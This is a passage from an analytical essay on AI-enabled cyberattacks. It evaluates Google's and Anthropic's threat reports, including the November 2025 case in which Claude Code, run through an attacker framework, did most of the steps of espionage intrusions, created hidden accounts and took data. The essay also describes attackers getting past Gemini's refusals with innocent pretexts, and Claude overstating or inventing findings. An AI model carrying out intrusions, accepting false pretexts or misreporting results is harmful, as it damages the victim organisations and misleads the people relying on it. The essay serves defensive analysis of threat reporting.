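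Google warned again on 16 November, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, quotes the company as saying that attackers now have AI continuously examine software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired, and build an attack for it without human involvement. Yet Google rated the overall threat "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks used no groundbreaking methods but exploited unfixed flaws much faster and on a larger scale.

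That is a real change from January 2025, when attackers mostly asked questions and pasted in code. It is also another reason not to judge uplift by novelty alone, since an organisation that takes two weeks to install an update is in more danger if attackers need only a day to exploit the flaw it fixes.

### What attackers do with open-weight models

Google's reports on Russia give some idea of how much an AI company can miss. In January 2025 the company had seen little Russian use of Gemini. By June it had found APT28 attacking Ukraine with malware that relied on Qwen. The Gemini figures were therefore a poor measure of Russian interest in AI.

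PROMPTSTEAL was still fairly easy to detect, because it used a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face and had to carry keys. If a group runs the model on its own server, no AI company can report what the group does with it. A phishing email or script written that way contains no key or prompt, so SentinelLABS's search would not find it. Attackers can also spread their work across several companies' commercial models. Google found a Chinese group, UNC5673, using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each company may see only part of what the group is doing.

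Without an AI company's logs, outside researchers depend largely on attackers' mistakes. Check Point Research got hold of planning files for VoidLink, a malware framework linked to China. The files, written in Chinese and apparently by a language model, laid out a work plan for three development teams. They also included a document generated by the AI coding tool TRAE that summarised the developer's first instructions. This is close to what an AI company would find in its logs, but Check Point got it without the company's help. In October 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on an attacker who used DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose maker publishes no misuse reports. Such finds prove that attackers use these models, but they depend too much on chance to show how often.

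Open-weight models also limit what guardrails, the safety measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, can achieve. A group that meets a refusal can instead run an open-weight model whose safety training it has removed. Google's evidence on guardrails is mixed. In January 2025 it reported that attackers had failed to get around Gemini's refusals with instructions copied from the internet. By November some had succeeded by giving an innocent reason for their questions, such as studying or taking part in a competition.

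Guerrero-Saade's podcast, Three Buddy Problem, has discussed this subject several times. The notes for Episode 82, *Cheap, AI-generated zero-days and the real meaning of 'advanced' malware*, cover VoidLink and an essay by the security researcher Sean Heelan, and call guardrails "mostly a comforting myth". The notes for Episode 98 suggest that guardrails may be security theatre. In Episode 118, the podcast discussed why defenders keep running into guardrails while the Chinese model GLM-5.3 does the work they ask for. If that is right, refusals can hinder defenders more than attackers, because a hacking group can switch to a Chinese model and a security team at a large company may not be allowed to.

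Guerrero-Saade took part in all three episodes, but the notes contain no quotes from him and don't show which host held which opinion. He isn't known to have written about Google's reports.

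## Anthropic's reports, from the November 2025 espionage case to September 2026

Until the autumn of 2025, AI companies mostly reported on attackers who asked a model questions or had it write code, then did the hacking themselves. That November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude had done most of the hacking in an espionage campaign. The report started an argument among security specialists about how much of it outsiders could believe.

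Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and, in a summary post, assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report presents the Chinese link as fact, without a confidence level or evidence.

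The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run commands. They connected it to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Once an operator had entered a target, the attackers' framework split the work into jobs, such as scanning servers or testing stolen passwords, and gave them to several copies of Claude. It kept the results and moved on to the next stage.

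Anthropic gives two examples, with times for Claude and the human operator. In one, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw that let outsiders send requests through one of its servers, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and broke in. That took Claude 1 to 4 hours, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude logged into a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. That took Claude 2 to 6 hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

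### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", meaning the individual steps of the break-ins. People still chose the targets and approved the riskier moves, such as using stolen passwords. Somebody also had to build the framework, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its estimate includes that work.

The estimate is based on the number and speed of the requests and how the activity was spread over time. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several every second. This shows only that a program was sending them, since no person could type that fast. At two requests a second, a thousand requests take just over eight minutes, so such a burst is very weak evidence of who did what over the whole campaign.

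The timed examples don't produce the figure either. Measured by time, the operator did only about 3 to 5% of the work in them, so the 10 to 20% that Anthropic assigns to humans must count something else, which Anthropic doesn't explain. Anthropic also describes the human part as a share of "total effort", which sounds broader than tactical work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* dropped the word "tactical" and reported that AI had executed 80–90% of operations, though it added "if accurate".

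Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to check every result carefully, and that this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An operator probably couldn't check six hours of work carefully in 20 minutes, although some checks, such as trying a password, are quick. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude was wrong, or whether those errors help explain why most of the attacks failed.

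The percentage also doesn't measure uplift. Without Claude, a skilled team with the same tools might have broken into the same organisations more slowly, or into only three of them in that time. We can't tell which from the fact that Claude did most of the steps.

### The dispute over the November report

Guerrero-Saade, Raiu and Naraine discussed the report on their podcast on 14 November 2025, the day after Anthropic published it. The summary of Three Buddy Problem's *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak, Chinese buses* (2025) includes the phrase "conflicting self-promotion". It doesn't attribute the phrase to any of the three or quote any of them, so it doesn't show what Guerrero-Saade thought or where he and his co-hosts disagreed.

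The summary doesn't explain what was conflicting, but the end of the report is an obvious candidate. Anthropic asks why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way, and answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It then urges security teams to experiment with AI, which turns a warning about the product into a reason to buy it. The notes for an October 2026 episode of Three Buddy Problem make a similar complaint and use the word "fear-mongering" for an Anthropic post about the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3. Again, the notes don't show who held this view.

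Anthropic's commercial motive gives outsiders a good reason to want to check its account, but the account contained very little they could check. The motive doesn't make the story false. Security vendors, including SentinelOne, also gain when people worry about hackers, and some of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing, since its product had helped attackers get into government agencies.

Toby Murray (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the report contains no indicators of compromise (IOCs), so defenders couldn't tell whether the same campaign had hit them. He contrasted it with a recent publication on Chinese espionage in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners gave detailed indicators.

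There was little worth publishing about the tools, because the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source ones that companies also use to test their own security. The fingerprint of a popular network scanner would match thousands of harmless copies. But the attackers also needed machines of their own, including a system that received a signal when an exploit had worked. If Anthropic had published the addresses of those machines, companies could have searched their logs for them. Anthropic contacted organisations it knew were affected, but it could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it couldn't rule out other victims.

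The ordinary tools also made some readers doubt that much had changed. Murray was not especially surprised by the claims, since many programmers already use Claude Code to get more done. A sceptic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* wondered why models would do what attackers want 90% of the time but stonewall everyone else.

But Anthropic had never claimed that the tools were new. It wrote that the attackers' framework "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Security people knew every step, but a model was now carrying out the steps in sequence, against several targets at once, and working out what to try next. This seems to me the better argument. The makers of another security podcast evidently thought the news important, as they called their episode *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*. Anthropic didn't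 help its case by calling the operation "highly sophisticated", since Guerrero-Saade had complained about the word "sophisticated" in 2018.

Only Anthropic could have seen the automation clearly. A victim's logs might show rapid scans and logins, but they wouldn't show that a model had chosen them. This is a strong argument for publishing, but it also means nobody else can confirm the central claim. MITRE later added the case to its catalogue of attacks as the *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but its entry cites Anthropic's report and so adds no independent evidence.

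### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic's next major publication on hacking, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covered 832 accounts rather than a single case. Anthropic had banned the accounts for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the TTPs from the summaries and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

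Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop hacking capabilities, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network). Over the year, use shifted a little towards live operations. Between the two halves of the study, capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%.

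Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three components.

| Component | Points | What the researchers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and whether the user had a tool that can automate actions |
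| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or possible consequences of the model's help |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such components, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. If somebody builds working malware with Claude, the case might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, because there is no sign that anyone has used the malware. Multiplying would give a score of zero, but adding gives 60, so the case still gets an investigator's attention. The drawback is that a high score reflects how worrying Anthropic finds the case and doesn't predict a successful attack.

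The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. This increase is less informative than it looks, because Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts that they knew enough about to map, and they concede that better detection may have contributed. For the same reason, the sample is poor evidence for their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They treat each account as one actor, although the same person may open several. They don't say how many accounts belonged to state actors.

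Their results on skill are more useful. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques correlated no more strongly. Removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers treat lateral movement as one of the more harmful activities.

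GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because an agent linked the techniques together and chose the next step. ATT&CK has no entries for this, so the researchers want MITRE to add categories for it. Microsoft had made a similar request in 2024.

The study also adds details missing from the November report. The attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. After breaking into a web server, Claude collected keys and access tokens and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a human then directed the download. Guru and colleagues write that the group compromised "critical infrastructure" as well as government targets. The November report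 doesn't mention critical infrastructure, and they don't explain the addition. They still don't name a victim or give the evidence for the Chinese attribution.

The accompanying LLM ATT&CK Navigator is an interactive map of the techniques and their risk scores. It can help a security team decide which attacks to prepare for, but the team can't use it to find a particular intruder, because Anthropic anonymised the accounts.

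Two days after the study appeared, Guerrero-Saade and his co-hosts recorded or released their hundredth episode, *Fast16, Fanny, and Stuxnet* (2026). The episode notes link to the study and the Navigator, and list segments of about seven minutes each on "The death of reading the report" and "Will the frontier labs stay in cybersecurity?" The notes contain no quotations from Guerrero-Saade on the study or either topic, and the headings don't reveal his views.

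Both questions matter for misuse reports. If analysts have a model read reports for them, data that software can search becomes more useful and a well-told story less so. If Anthropic stopped investigating misuse, no security vendor could take over, because none has Claude's logs.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, looks much more like traditional threat intelligence. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, propaganda and surveillance as well as hacking. Anthropic labels each group GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. Malpedia, a malware library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists 37 of these labels for the report.

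Such labels help other researchers only if those researchers can connect the labels to groups they already know. Anthropic's November report didn't make that connection for GTG-1002, but Anthropic later did so for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group. It wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also published the online name of a Russian-speaking operator, "JackPoterz". This attribution is more careful than the one in November, and other researchers have something to compare it with.

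GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to trick the guests into installing malware. In a separate intrusion, it took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

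Here Anthropic describes what the attackers stole, names seven pieces of malware and includes a section for indicators of compromise. Microsoft had published a report on the same hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, calling it CaptiveCrunch, so readers can compare the two companies' accounts. For the Russian case, this addresses much of what Murray and other critics had objected to in November, but their objections to the November case itself remain.

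The indicators may not stay useful for long, however. GTG-20006 had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware, and modify and rebuild any program that was detected. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu had raised this problem with ProjectSauron in 2017, but if agents can make such changes automatically, many more groups can make them. Anthropic argues that attackers could, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often it worked.

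Anthropic has also improved how it assesses uplift. It now looks at the attackers' speed, the scale of their operations and how deeply they got into each target, which is a broader test than OpenAI's usual one of novelty.

The best figures come from a criminal case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

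These numbers show how fast the attackers were with AI, but Anthropic gives no measurements of similar break-ins without it. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is an estimate by the company whose model the attackers used.

The report does strengthen the claim that November's automation was important. Anthropic found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and notes that anyone can now download software that provides much of the framework. Google's 2026 reports of agents carrying out several stages of an attack also support the claim. So even if the 80 to 90% figure was a rough guess, the November case was probably an early example of a real trend.

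Guerrero-Saade is not known to have commented on the September report. The report's hacking cases all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards, but it can't count misuse it failed to detect.
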